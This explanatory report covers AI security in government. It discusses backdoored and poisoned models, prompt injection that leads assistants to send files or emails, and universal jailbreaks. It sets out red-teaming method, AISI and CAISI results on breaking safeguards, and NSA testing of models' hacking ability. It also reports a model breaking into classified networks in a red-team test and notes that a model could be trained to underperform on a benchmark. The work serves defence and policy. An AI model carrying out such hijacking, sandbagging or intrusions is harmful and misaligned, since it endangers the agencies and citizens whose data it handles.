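Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Some model file formats can include code that runs when a computer loads the model, so an attacker can use a model file to spread ordinary malware without changing the model's answers.

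The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) covered such risks in guidance on AI supply chains, first published in October. Agencies from seven other countries helped revise it and co-signed the new version in March 2026. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations* lists America's NSA, Britain's NCSC and South Korea's NIS among them. The Asia Business Daily's *NIS and Overseas Cybersecurity Agencies Announce AI Supply Chain Risks* reported that hidden backdoors were among the Australians' main concerns. The revision added advice to quarantine and test outside data before using it (MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026)).

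The full text, also published as the New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services. It notes that in 2025 people were still uploading malicious model files to popular sharing sites, whose security checks did not flag them. The agencies recommend file formats that can hold only weights. These formats prevent hidden code from running when a model is loaded and have few drawbacks.

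They also advise buyers to verify files with a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If someone changes the file after the developer publishes it, the code will no longer match. But a checksum shows only that the buyer has the file the developer released. It would match for every backdoored model in the poisoning experiments, because the backdoor was already in the weights when training finished.

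A government that uses a model over the internet has no model file to check, so it has to rely on the supplier's security and on the contract. The agencies suggest contracts that restrict the supplier's use of customer data for training, give the customer a right to audit, and set out what happens if the service stops. They also want organisations to keep a list of approved model versions and test each new one before using it. Those tests should catch a version that has become less accurate, but would probably miss a backdoor.

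The guidance says that hostile actors are already poisoning training data, without naming the attackers or the victims. The published experiments show what an attacker could do to a model, but none involves a backdoor that a state planted in a real government assistant.

### How well the leading developers protect their models

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3 on a five-level scale. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the scale to describe how well a company protects its model weights from theft. According to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, a rating of about 3 suggests that a company can keep out ordinary criminals but not a highly capable state. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security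 official who has studied the companies' practices, told the newspaper that their rating was well below what they needed against China.

The ratings came from two unnamed people, and Reuters couldn't verify them (Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, and that the company publishes little about its security controls to avoid helping attackers (The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*). Ratings from an outside review of this kind could easily be a level too low or too high.

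However, Anthropic had reached much the same conclusion in an August risk report. It said its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers, and that it believed no leading developer had reached that standard. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, a spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools (ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026)). The Financial Times story contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

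The rating concerns theft of the model's weights, which would not in itself give the thief a ministry's files or conversations. But a foreign intelligence service with its own copy of the model could run it without the developer's safeguards and practise jailbreaks and prompt injections without the developer noticing.

To plant a backdoor in the supplier's model, an attacker would need permission to change files or training data as well as to copy them. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that China could do this to systems meant for American defence or infrastructure. The worry is reasonable, since an intruder who can steal the weights may be close to being able to alter them.

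### Chinese models and three separate problems

A government that uses a Chinese supplier also has to consider what the Chinese government could order the company to do. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Government agencies that assess Chinese chatbots often report weak security, data sent abroad and political slant together, although each problem has a different remedy.

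The most detailed security figures come from America's CAISSI. In September 2025, when it was called CAISI, it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

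The announcement was openly political. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", and the president's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. The politics are a reason to read the measurements carefully, though they don't make them wrong. The "12 times" figure could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and a ministry would want to know which. The 8% is the result for one common technique, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded far more often against defences that had looked just as good. The scores also leave out any guardrails an operator might add.

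None of the key findings was that DeepSeek's models contained a backdoor. Ordinary benchmarks would probably not have found one.

CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. South Korea's NIS had said in February 2025 that DeepSeek's app gave different answers in Korean and in Chinese about the origin of kimchi. The NIS also said the app collected too much personal data, including users' typing patterns. In November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau reported excessive data collection and pro-Beijing answers after inspecting five Chinese chatbots.

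| Problem | Does it go away if a government runs the model on its own servers? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Weak security | No, the model is just as easy to manipulate | Guardrails and strict permissions |
| Data sent abroad | Yes, if the servers have no connection to the supplier | Blocking the supplier's app on official devices |
| Political slant | No, it is in the weights | Further training, and keeping the model away from political subjects |

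The same finding can matter a lot to one department and very little to another. A slanted account of Taiwan's history would be a serious fault in a tool that briefs diplomats. It is unlikely to affect a tool that sorts emails about parking permits, although that tool could still be easy to hijack. Banning Chinese apps protects the data that officials would have typed into them, but it does not stop a contractor from building a product on a downloaded Chinese model.

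CAISI's later evaluations have mostly made news for their findings about capability. It judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025 (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*). In April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). A smaller gap makes cheap Chinese models more tempting to buyers, but doesn't show whether they have become harder to hijack.

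### Buying, hosting or building a model

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the ways a government can get a model. The choice is usually about cost and national independence, but each option also exposes the government to different attacks.

| Option | What the government controls | Main risks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Use a supplier's model over the internet | Its own prompts and the contract | Data leaves the government's network, and the supplier may suffer a breach or change the model |
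| Run a private copy in an approved cloud | Where the data goes, and usually when the model changes | Hidden behaviour in a model the government can't inspect |
| Adapt an open-weight model and run it in-house | The weights, the servers and any further training | Poison from the original training, and the government's own security mistakes |
| Train a model from scratch | Every stage | Poisoned web text, high cost and probably a weaker model |

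GOV.UK Chat is closest to the private copy because it uses Anthropic's model in an Amazon account that GDS controls. An underrated security advantage of a fixed version is that test results still apply the following month. Hosting in Europe doesn't fully remove the data from American control, because American courts can order American companies to hand over data they hold abroad.

When a government runs an open-weight model on its own systems, its data stays there and its experts can examine the weights. They may still not know what the model learned from, because developers often publish the weights without the training data. The government also has to do the security work that a large supplier would do, and a ministry's IT department may well be easier to break into than Anthropic.

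A few countries have paid for national models trained from scratch, including Switzerland's Apertus, but a national laboratory that trains on the public web will still take in the same planted documents as everyone else. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents affected small models as well as large ones, so a small national model would have no obvious protection. The laboratory could reduce the risk by using only carefully chosen sources, but it would then have much less text to train on.

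Lu and colleagues expect most governments to mix these options, using commercial models for routine work and options that give them more control for sensitive tasks. SkillsFuture Singapore, a public training agency, combines a bought model with its own private database to analyse 30,000 customer cases a quarter. Lu and colleagues also advise governments to avoid depending on one supplier, which would help if a department had to drop a compromised model quickly.

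A private copy of a strong commercial model seems a sensible choice for a public chatbot that reads only published guidance, because an attacker could steal little from it. When a model handles secret files, the network around it probably matters more than who trained it. On a network with no outside connection, a backdoor in the model could still corrupt an answer, but the model could not send the files to an attacker.

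## How security agencies test government assistants

A government can have people attack a finished assistant before an enemy does, a practice known as red teaming. This is useful because the government can't check everything that went into a model it bought from someone else. Red teaming achieves little unless the owner decides beforehand which attacker the testers should imitate and what would count as a failure, and is willing to change the system afterwards.

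### A test from start to finish

Suppose a ministry wants to test a staff assistant that can search case files and send emails. The ministry and the testers first agree on which attacker to test against. It might be a stranger who can only email the ministry, or a spy with a contractor's login. The stranger has to hide instructions in emails and rely on the assistant to follow them, while the spy can question the assistant directly and open anything the contractor could. An assistant that easily resists the stranger may still reveal far too much to the spy.

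They also need a definition of failure that two people would apply in the same way. "The assistant opens a file that the user has no permission to read" is a good one, because testers can check it in the logs. For offensive or misleading answers, the definition needs written examples. The Government Digital Service used six criteria to evaluate GOV.UK Chat, and one of them, "reputational safety", covered inappropriate as well as inaccurate answers. It is best to agree on the definition before the test, because an owner who first sees a bad answer a week before launch will be tempted to excuse it.

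The testers then need access. For ordinary security tests of government systems, the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) tells customers to hand over network plans and any current vulnerability report, set up test accounts and allow a realistic amount of time. Testers of an assistant should also get its prompts, a list of its tools and the result of the guardrail checks on each message. A real attacker wouldn't start with this information, but a state could steal it or spend months working it out, while the testers may have only a few weeks.

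Testers can most safely attack a copy of the system filled with invented case files, so that a successful theft harms nobody. The copy must have the same permissions as the real assistant. If the developers switch off email in the copy as a precaution, the testers can't check whether a hostile document could make the assistant send a file to a stranger.

Testers usually combine manual work with automated search when they attack an assistant. A person might find that the assistant obeys instructions in a fake letter of complaint, and software can then try thousands of versions of the letter. AISI's team used both methods when it got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. Automated search is easy to repeat, but relying on it alone would be a mistake, because human attackers as a group did better than it did in the study of 12 defences by Nasr and colleagues.

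Testers often use a language model to grade the assistant's answers, because there can be thousands of them. This works less well when few attempts succeed. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 attempts succeed, and that the grading model catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 1% of the failures. Staff would have to read about 109 flagged answers to find nine real successes. The tenth would be among the other 9,891 answers, and reading 500 of those at random would give only a 5% chance of finding it. Grading the assistant's actions is much easier, because testers can check the log to see whether it opened the file or sent the email.

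The developers then fix what they can. Blocking the exact wording of a successful attack is quick but nearly useless, because the attacker can reword it. Removing the assistant's permission to email outside addresses stops any attack that depends on sending such emails, however it is worded. Changes to prompts and guardrails fall between these extremes, and may or may not work against the next variation.

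A retest should therefore include the original successful attacks and new variations of them, preferably written by someone who didn't design the fix. It should also include ordinary questions to check that the fix hasn't made the assistant refuse them. The Government Digital Service similarly required each change to GOV.UK Chat to improve performance on at least one of the six criteria without making it worse on the others.

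Some risk will remain, and the person accountable for the service should decide whether to accept it, because testers know how likely an attack is to work but not how much the public would lose if the service closed. The official *GOV.UK Chat* record names GDS's director of products and services as the senior responsible owner. An owner can also choose an option between a full launch and cancellation. For the app pilot, GDS capped users at 2,000 and planned to withdraw access after four weeks.

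### What a security agency knows, and what it doesn't

Any competent security company could carry out most of these steps. An intelligence or security agency is most useful at the start, when the ministry has to choose which threat to test against. The agency may know from secret reporting that a particular foreign service has broken into one of the ministry's suppliers or started planting instructions in documents. The testers can then focus on that route instead of guessing.

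Agencies can also employ skilled attackers with security clearances to test systems that most outsiders are not allowed to see. Agencies can then compare findings across many organisations. If five departments use the same email assistant and testers find the same flaw at two of them, a central agency can warn the other three.

Security agencies are less likely to know the service being tested. A GCHQ analyst would probably not have noticed GOV.UK Chat's mistake about tax-free childcare, which a tax expert spotted at launch. GDS had content designers and specialists from other departments review answers to catch such errors. Someone who knows the users can also tell testers which strange-looking questions are normal, which helps reduce false alarms.

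Secrecy limits what an agency can pass on. It may tell a product team without clearances to disable a feature but not explain why, which makes it hard for the team to judge whether a less drastic fix would work. AISI, although a civilian body, also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, according to The Indian Express.

### Britain: a civilian tester and an approved company

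The public record shows three testers for GOV.UK Chat: AISI, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (a government team that builds AI tools) and whoever carried out the IT Health Check. AISI and the Incubator were already helping GDS before the 2024 pilot, according to the government's *GOV.UK Chat* post on jailbreaking. AISI also gave sensible help with the design of the guardrails, but this meant it later tested defences it had helped to shape, so it is useful that someone else tested them too.

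An IT Health Check is a penetration test of a public-sector system. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* defines a penetration test as an attempt to breach a system's security with the tools and techniques an adversary might use. Testers usually look for weaknesses such as out-of-date software, weak passwords and databases that outsiders can reach. For GOV.UK Chat, these checks matter most for the logs of what people typed. The health check GDS finished in September 2025 also covered jailbreaking.

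The NCSC has an official role in many of these checks, though it usually doesn't do the testing itself. Through its CHECK scheme, it approves companies to test public bodies and critical infrastructure, as CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)* explains. *Penetration testing services*, from the approved company BSI, describes health checks as part of this work. The NCSC assesses each company when it joins and samples its work during the year. Testers need a security clearance and a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council.

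The companies must also send the NCSC their reports on any system classified below SECRET. The NCSC uses the reports to check the companies' work and to look for weaknesses that many organisations share. It promises not to "name and shame" anyone but admits that some customers are still uncomfortable about handing the reports over.

The official record doesn't show which company carried out GOV.UK Chat's health check, or whether that company belonged to CHECK. It probably did, since Professional Security reported in 2023 that the NCSC advised all government bodies to use CHECK-approved testers. If so, the NCSC would have received the company's report.

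Neither the official record nor GDS's posts about testing GOV.UK Chat name GCHQ or the NCSC as a direct tester. GDS has mentioned unnamed "other security experts", so the agencies could have taken part, but this is not enough to conclude that British intelligence tested the chatbot. The known links are less direct. AISI employs people from the intelligence agencies, and it worked with the NCSC on *From bugs to bypasses*, a study of how people should report weaknesses in AI safeguards.

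CHECK approval is also weaker evidence of skill with language models than it may sound. The buyer's guide warns that the NCSC hasn't assessed any company's ability to analyse specialist technologies, such as industrial control equipment. It doesn't mention language models, but a buyer would be wise to apply the warning to them and ask who on the team has attacked one before.

According to the official record, both AISI and the health check found the chatbot resilient. The record doesn't include how many attacks the testers tried, how long they spent or how many attacks worked, so readers can't tell how rigorous the testing was or how well the chatbot withstood it.

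### AISI's figures for breaking safeguards

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published much better data on commercial models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of work on more than 30 advanced systems. To test safeguards, the testers measured how much expert time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. They found one for every system whose safeguards they tested. The jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

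The time needed to break an AI system's safeguards rose a lot in at least one case. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart by asking both for help with misusing biology. An expert broke the older one in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new kind of attack. AISI credits extra layers of defence, including training models to refuse, monitoring conversations as they happen and fixing jailbreaks quickly.

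It is easy to read too much into the 40-fold figure, which compares only two systems on one of the subjects that companies defend most heavily. The figure is large partly because the older system fell to a known trick. The six hours that AISI needed in 2026 to get hacking tips out of ChatGPT do not extend the trend, because hacking is a different subject. A rise from 10 minutes to seven hours may be enough to make a hobbyist give up, but a state can assign an employee to the task for a day.

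Even so, hours of expert effort are a more useful result than "passed" or "failed", because an owner can compare them with the effort an attacker is likely to spend. They also show why repairs matter. If the developer closes each hole within a day, the attacker has to spend those seven hours again each time, and may lose access in between. Testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) send their findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. AISI says its joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards found dozens of weaknesses.

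Progress was much slower elsewhere. Some recent systems could still be broken with simple jailbreaks that anyone could find, and the same model could be far easier to break on other subjects than on biology. A developer that has worked hard to stop its model helping with anthrax may have done little to stop it insulting a minister or inventing a benefit rule, so public bodies have to test for those failures themselves.

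More capable models aren't necessarily safer. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI found that the effort a company put into its defences mattered more.

Open-weight models did badly because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse, or switch off a separate monitor. If a ministry runs such a model on its own servers, members of the public can't alter that copy, but the ministry has to supply the monitors that a commercial developer might otherwise run. An attacker can also practise attacks on an identical copy.

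### South Korea: review by the intelligence agency

According to Chambers, South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) reviews the security of public bodies' information system projects and sets security measures for their use of cloud computing, under Article 9 of the decree on its cybersecurity work. A ministry's chatbot would normally count as such a project, so it would need an NIS security review before launch.

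The NIS has recently rewritten the guideline that public bodies follow. ZDNet Korea's *국정원, 망분리→N2SF '대체' 내달 시행…새 지침 발표* (2026) reported in April that the new version, due to take effect in May, would add security measures for building AI systems. It would also let public bodies skip the review in minor cases, such as a change of contractor, which suggests that the review is otherwise compulsory. Neither Chambers nor the press reports on the guideline mention a legal duty to let testers attack the chatbot before launch.

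That gap matters more now because the NIS is relaxing an older protection, the separation of public bodies' office networks from the internet. In 2023 the agency said that state bodies should build AI models inside the administrative network, according to 세계일보's *국정원 “챗GPT 보안 가이드라인 수립, 6월 중 배포*. The new guideline replaces separation with N2SF, which sorts data into classified, sensitive and open, and applies different controls to each. Officials will be able to use cloud services and AI more easily, but isolation also kept an assistant from sending stolen files to outsiders. Once the assistant has an outside connection, the ministry depends much more on permissions and testing.

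Park Jeong-in, a law professor, argues in *공공부문 AI 보안, N2SF 2.0 제정 필요성…AI시대 새로운 안전장치* (박) that N2SF examines the data but not the AI. In his example, an official removes the names from a report before giving it to a chatbot, which then identifies the people from other details. He wants the law to require an assessment of what an AI system could infer. The interior ministry plans an impact assessment for public-sector AI, but *정부, 'AI 민주정부' 본격 추진…복지·안전·세금 24시간 AI 상담* (김) describes it as covering benefits, privacy and responsibility, and does not list resistance to attack.

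Park's criticism is a fair description of N2SF, but the NIS evaluates AI models in other work. Its National AI Security Center opened in 2025, and the agency plans to extend its safety evaluations from language models to agents, according to *국정원 추진 9대 사이버보안 정책...AI방어팀 세계 첫 구축* (방, 2026). It is unclear whether a ministry has to pass such an evaluation before its staff can use an assistant.

The NIS also influences assistants before anyone tests them. It issued an AI security guidebook in December 2025 (아시아경제's *국정원, 해외 사이버안보기관과 AI 공급망 위험·완화방안 발표*). The technology company LG CNS follows NIS standards when it builds guardrails for public bodies, including filters for hostile prompts and personal data (비즈한국's *Enemy of Public AI* (2026)). A central standard raises the minimum level of security for every ministry, but it also helps attackers predict which defenses most ministries have installed.

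In July 2026 two civilian bodies, the science ministry and the Korea Internet & Security Agency, published a guide to AI red teaming. The guide should help organisations check their own services, according to 방 (2026) in *AI 보안위협 이렇게 대응하세요"...과기정통부, 매뉴얼 발간*. A ministry could use it to attack its own chatbot before the NIS review.

### The United States: methods for the buyer

In the United States, GSA is both the buyer and the evaluator for USAi, the shared federal platform. Under the March 2026 agreement, the civilian CAISI (now CAISSI) supplies software tools and advice on method. GSA says it uses them to compare models, choose and interpret benchmarks, and test assistants on the work that federal employees actually do. The two bodies also plan guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

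NIST says the work will cover security as well as performance, and will include tools for measuring how well systems work after agencies start using them. Testing systems in real work is a strength because many problems appear only when thousands of people use a system in ways its designers didn't expect. It also helps provide knowledge about users, which security agencies tend to lack.

But neither announcement mentions red teaming or gives any results. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, and many defences that looked excellent on fixed tests then failed against adaptive attackers, which is a good reason not to rely on one. GSA also has an interest in good results, since its stated aim is to help agencies adopt AI faster. CAISI's hijacking tests of DeepSeek's agents showed that it has the skills to act as an independent attacker, but the announcements describe it as an adviser.

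CAISI also has much less money than its British counterpart, AISI. The Indian Express put CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $10 million and AISI's government backing at £360 million, although the British figure may cover several years. No intelligence agency appears in the USAi agreement, and the NSA's classified tests of frontier models are separate from it.

| | Britain (GOV.UK Chat) | South Korea | United States (USAi) |
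|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the assistant | AISI, the Incubator for AI and a health-check team | The NIS reviews the project | GSA, with methods from CAISI |
| Known role of an intelligence agency | The NCSC approves companies for such checks | The NIS writes the rules and carries out the review | None named |
| Main strength | Specialists attack the system itself | A ministry can't easily avoid the review | Tests use real federal work |
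| Main weakness | Almost no published detail | No clear duty to attack the chatbot | No sign of an independent attacker |

Britain has the best evidence of a real attack on a finished assistant, and would have the strongest arrangement if it published how much effort the attack took and how many attempts succeeded. South Korea's system is more binding. A law requiring both a review and an attack by independent testers would be better than either country's system.

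### Why a pass expires

A test result applies to one version of an assistant and the attacks known at the time. The official record gives the exact version of GOV.UK Chat's model, whose name includes the date 14 May 2025. If GDS replaces that model, the old result becomes a rough guide at best. AISI found a weak correlation between models' capability and their resistance to attack, so even a more capable model could make the chatbot easier to jailbreak.

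Smaller changes can also affect security. If users complain that an assistant refuses too many questions, a developer might add a line to the prompt telling it to be as helpful as possible, without thinking of this as a security change. The complaints may stop, but some jailbreaks that used to fail may begin to work.

An assistant that gains new tools needs new tests. South Korea's shared AI platform for officials began trials in November 2025 and offers 11 models, seven of them foreign (서, 2026, *'삼성SDS 5종·네이버클라우드 6종'⋯정부 '공무원용 AI' LLM 모델 살펴보니*). The government is now adding more agents and a connection to outside networks in a project worth 6.6 billion won (한, 2026, *범정부 AI 공통기반, 챗봇 넘어 에이전트로…최신 민간 모델 품는다*). Testing a chatbot that summarised documents on a closed network would reveal very little about the security of an agent that can act and reach outside networks. The 11 models could also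 respond differently to the same hostile document, so testing one can't cover them all.

The NIS's exemption for a simple change of contractor could be a problem for chatbots, because a new contractor may bring a different model, guardrails and prompts. Replacing the company that maintains a payroll database, by contrast, may leave the software unchanged. The exemption is reasonable only if "simple" excludes any change to the model, guardrails or prompts.

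An assistant can also become easier to attack without changing, for example if someone publishes a new jailbreak the day after the test ends. The 10-minute result shows how much this matters, because the expert didn't have to invent a new attack.

A full red-team exercise after every edit would be too expensive. A practical compromise is to save every attack that has worked and rerun them all automatically whenever the model, prompt or guardrails change. This would catch old vulnerabilities that have returned, but not new ones, so human testers should try to break the assistant again when it gets a new tool or new data, and at fixed intervals even if nothing has changed. The supplier's contract should require notice before any change of model, because the owner may otherwise learn of the change only after an attacker has exploited it.

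## The NSA's classified model tests and the dispute over secrecy

GSA evaluates the assistants on USAi to see how well they do federal work, while the National Security Agency (NSA) tests models to measure how well they can hack. President Trump gave the NSA this job in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. The three-page order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), leaves the most important details to secret government documents.

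### How a model becomes a "covered frontier model"

The order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The Pentagon acts through the NSA's director, and Homeland Security through CISA, the civilian cyber security agency. The three departments also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

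*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the NSA as leading this group. The order itself lists the Treasury first, but it leaves the decision on covered models to the NSA's director, who must consult CISA and the White House's cyber security and science advisers.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define the term any further. Suppose the benchmark consists of 50 simulated break-ins and the threshold is 20 successes. A model that completed 19 would avoid the extra scrutiny, though it might be just as dangerous as one that completed 20. Outsiders can't tell whether the real benchmark resembles this example.

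A developer can ask the government to assess a model that is still in development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. If a company planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government's access could start at the end of January. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to let partners such as hospitals or power companies use the model to find their own weaknesses before criminals get something similar.

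All of this is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers refuse to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

In practice, companies may find it difficult to refuse. In the same month as the order, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its most advanced models. Companies have a strong reason to cooperate if they know the government can stop a release by other means. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, but he doesn't name the models or explain what happened to them, so it is hard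 to judge how far the practice has moved from the order.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The tests under the order measure a model's ability to attack other people's computers and do not certify that a government chatbot built on the model resists attack.

Suppose a department builds a benefits chatbot on a model that the NSA examined for 30 days before its release. The NSA might know how quickly the model can break into a simulated network, but it would know nothing about the chatbot's prompts, documents or permissions, because the department built the chatbot after the test. A supplier could still truthfully advertise the model as "tested by the NSA", so a buyer should ask what the test measured.

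If anything, "covered" status is a reason for more care, because an attacker who hijacks an agent gets a better tool if the underlying model has strong hacking skills.

The White House has also told developers that the programme won't include open-weight models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. This exclusion is odd because testing before release is arguably more valuable for open-weight models. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A ministry whose assistant runs on an open-weight model will get no help from the programme.

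### The NSA as tester and customer

Three days after the order, Trump issued a related directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to the heads of the defence and intelligence agencies. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and put speed of adoption ahead of caution, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). It tells the agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. It also directs the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments to help companies protect their data centres and models, possibly through joint testing. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

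As a tester, the NSA may therefore want to delay a new model's release, but as a customer it wants the model as soon as possible. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, spoke mainly as a customer when he told a conference, "We want access to all the models".

Kosiba didn't name any companies or say whether the NSA had received an unreleased model. Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy on a government system, or testing classified networks with it. His remark shows what the agency wants, but not that the testing programme was working.

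### A framework that only the participants can read

The government finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but did not publish it. Participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, can read it (AI Now Institute, *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*).

On 1 September, the campaign group Protect Democracy sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority behind the scheme (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but in early November the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release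 Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The White House argues that some aspects of the evaluation need protection. That is reasonable for the benchmark's tasks, since a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. The argument is much less convincing for the list of participants or the legal basis, which wouldn't help anyone break into a network. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports that the group wants an injunction only against withholding unclassified records, so it could win without exposing any classified tests.

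### CAISI's work goes quiet

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian body that has since become CAISSI, was already testing models before the order. It had agreements from 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026). Some were of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*). The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings (The Decoder, *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*).

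So a civilian agency could already do much of what the order asked for, though its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP.

In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. The Wall Street Journal reported this, citing unnamed people, in an article that the Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The article identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those who gave the instruction. Its unnamed sources said the White House had also made CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had created a new group to do CAISI's job. OpenAI argued for keeping CAISI strong, while some White House advisers worried that strict testing by any agency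 would slow the industry down.

A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. She gave no reason for the halt.

CAISI continued testing for the government's own use, but AP found in November that it was still not publishing results, three months after the government had finished the framework. A pause in publishing limited to the order's first 60 days would have been easy to defend.

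This is a loss for anyone choosing a model for a government assistant. CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek measured how often agents obeyed malicious instructions, which such a buyer needs to know. A classified benchmark of hacking ability does not provide that information, even to an official with clearance to read the results.

### Britain loses access and regains it

Secrecy also affected Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had routinely tested American models before their release. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the institute. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. He also said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

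Later that month, Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first and that this policy applied to every new frontier model (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

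The American reason makes some sense. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, each additional organisation with early access increases the risk of a leak. But Britain uses much of the same software, so delaying AISI's access gives the people defending British networks less warning.

On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again be able to test the most powerful models before release. He was confident about the latest generation but said that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology," nobody should assume that any outcome is permanent (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in December, so it is testing new American models again.

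The dispute mattered less for GOV.UK Chat than for Britain's wider defences. AISI can attack a finished chatbot with GDS's permission, and GDS is unlikely to use a model that only selected American organisations can obtain. Lack of early access to a model mainly delays AISI's testing, though it may also prevent AISI from examining a version with the safeguards removed.

### Why use an intelligence agency?

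The NSA breaks into foreign networks and watches foreign services try to break into American ones, so it can build tests around the defences that real attackers face and the methods they use. A civilian laboratory has to rely more on published cases. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack the top models. CAISI's 40 evaluations suggest that this is an overstatement, though the NSA is much larger.

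Some tests also need people with security clearances. In June, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to Defense One (2026), an American official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood and the work was a red-team test of internal networks. Either way, no university or commercial tester could have done this work without special permission.

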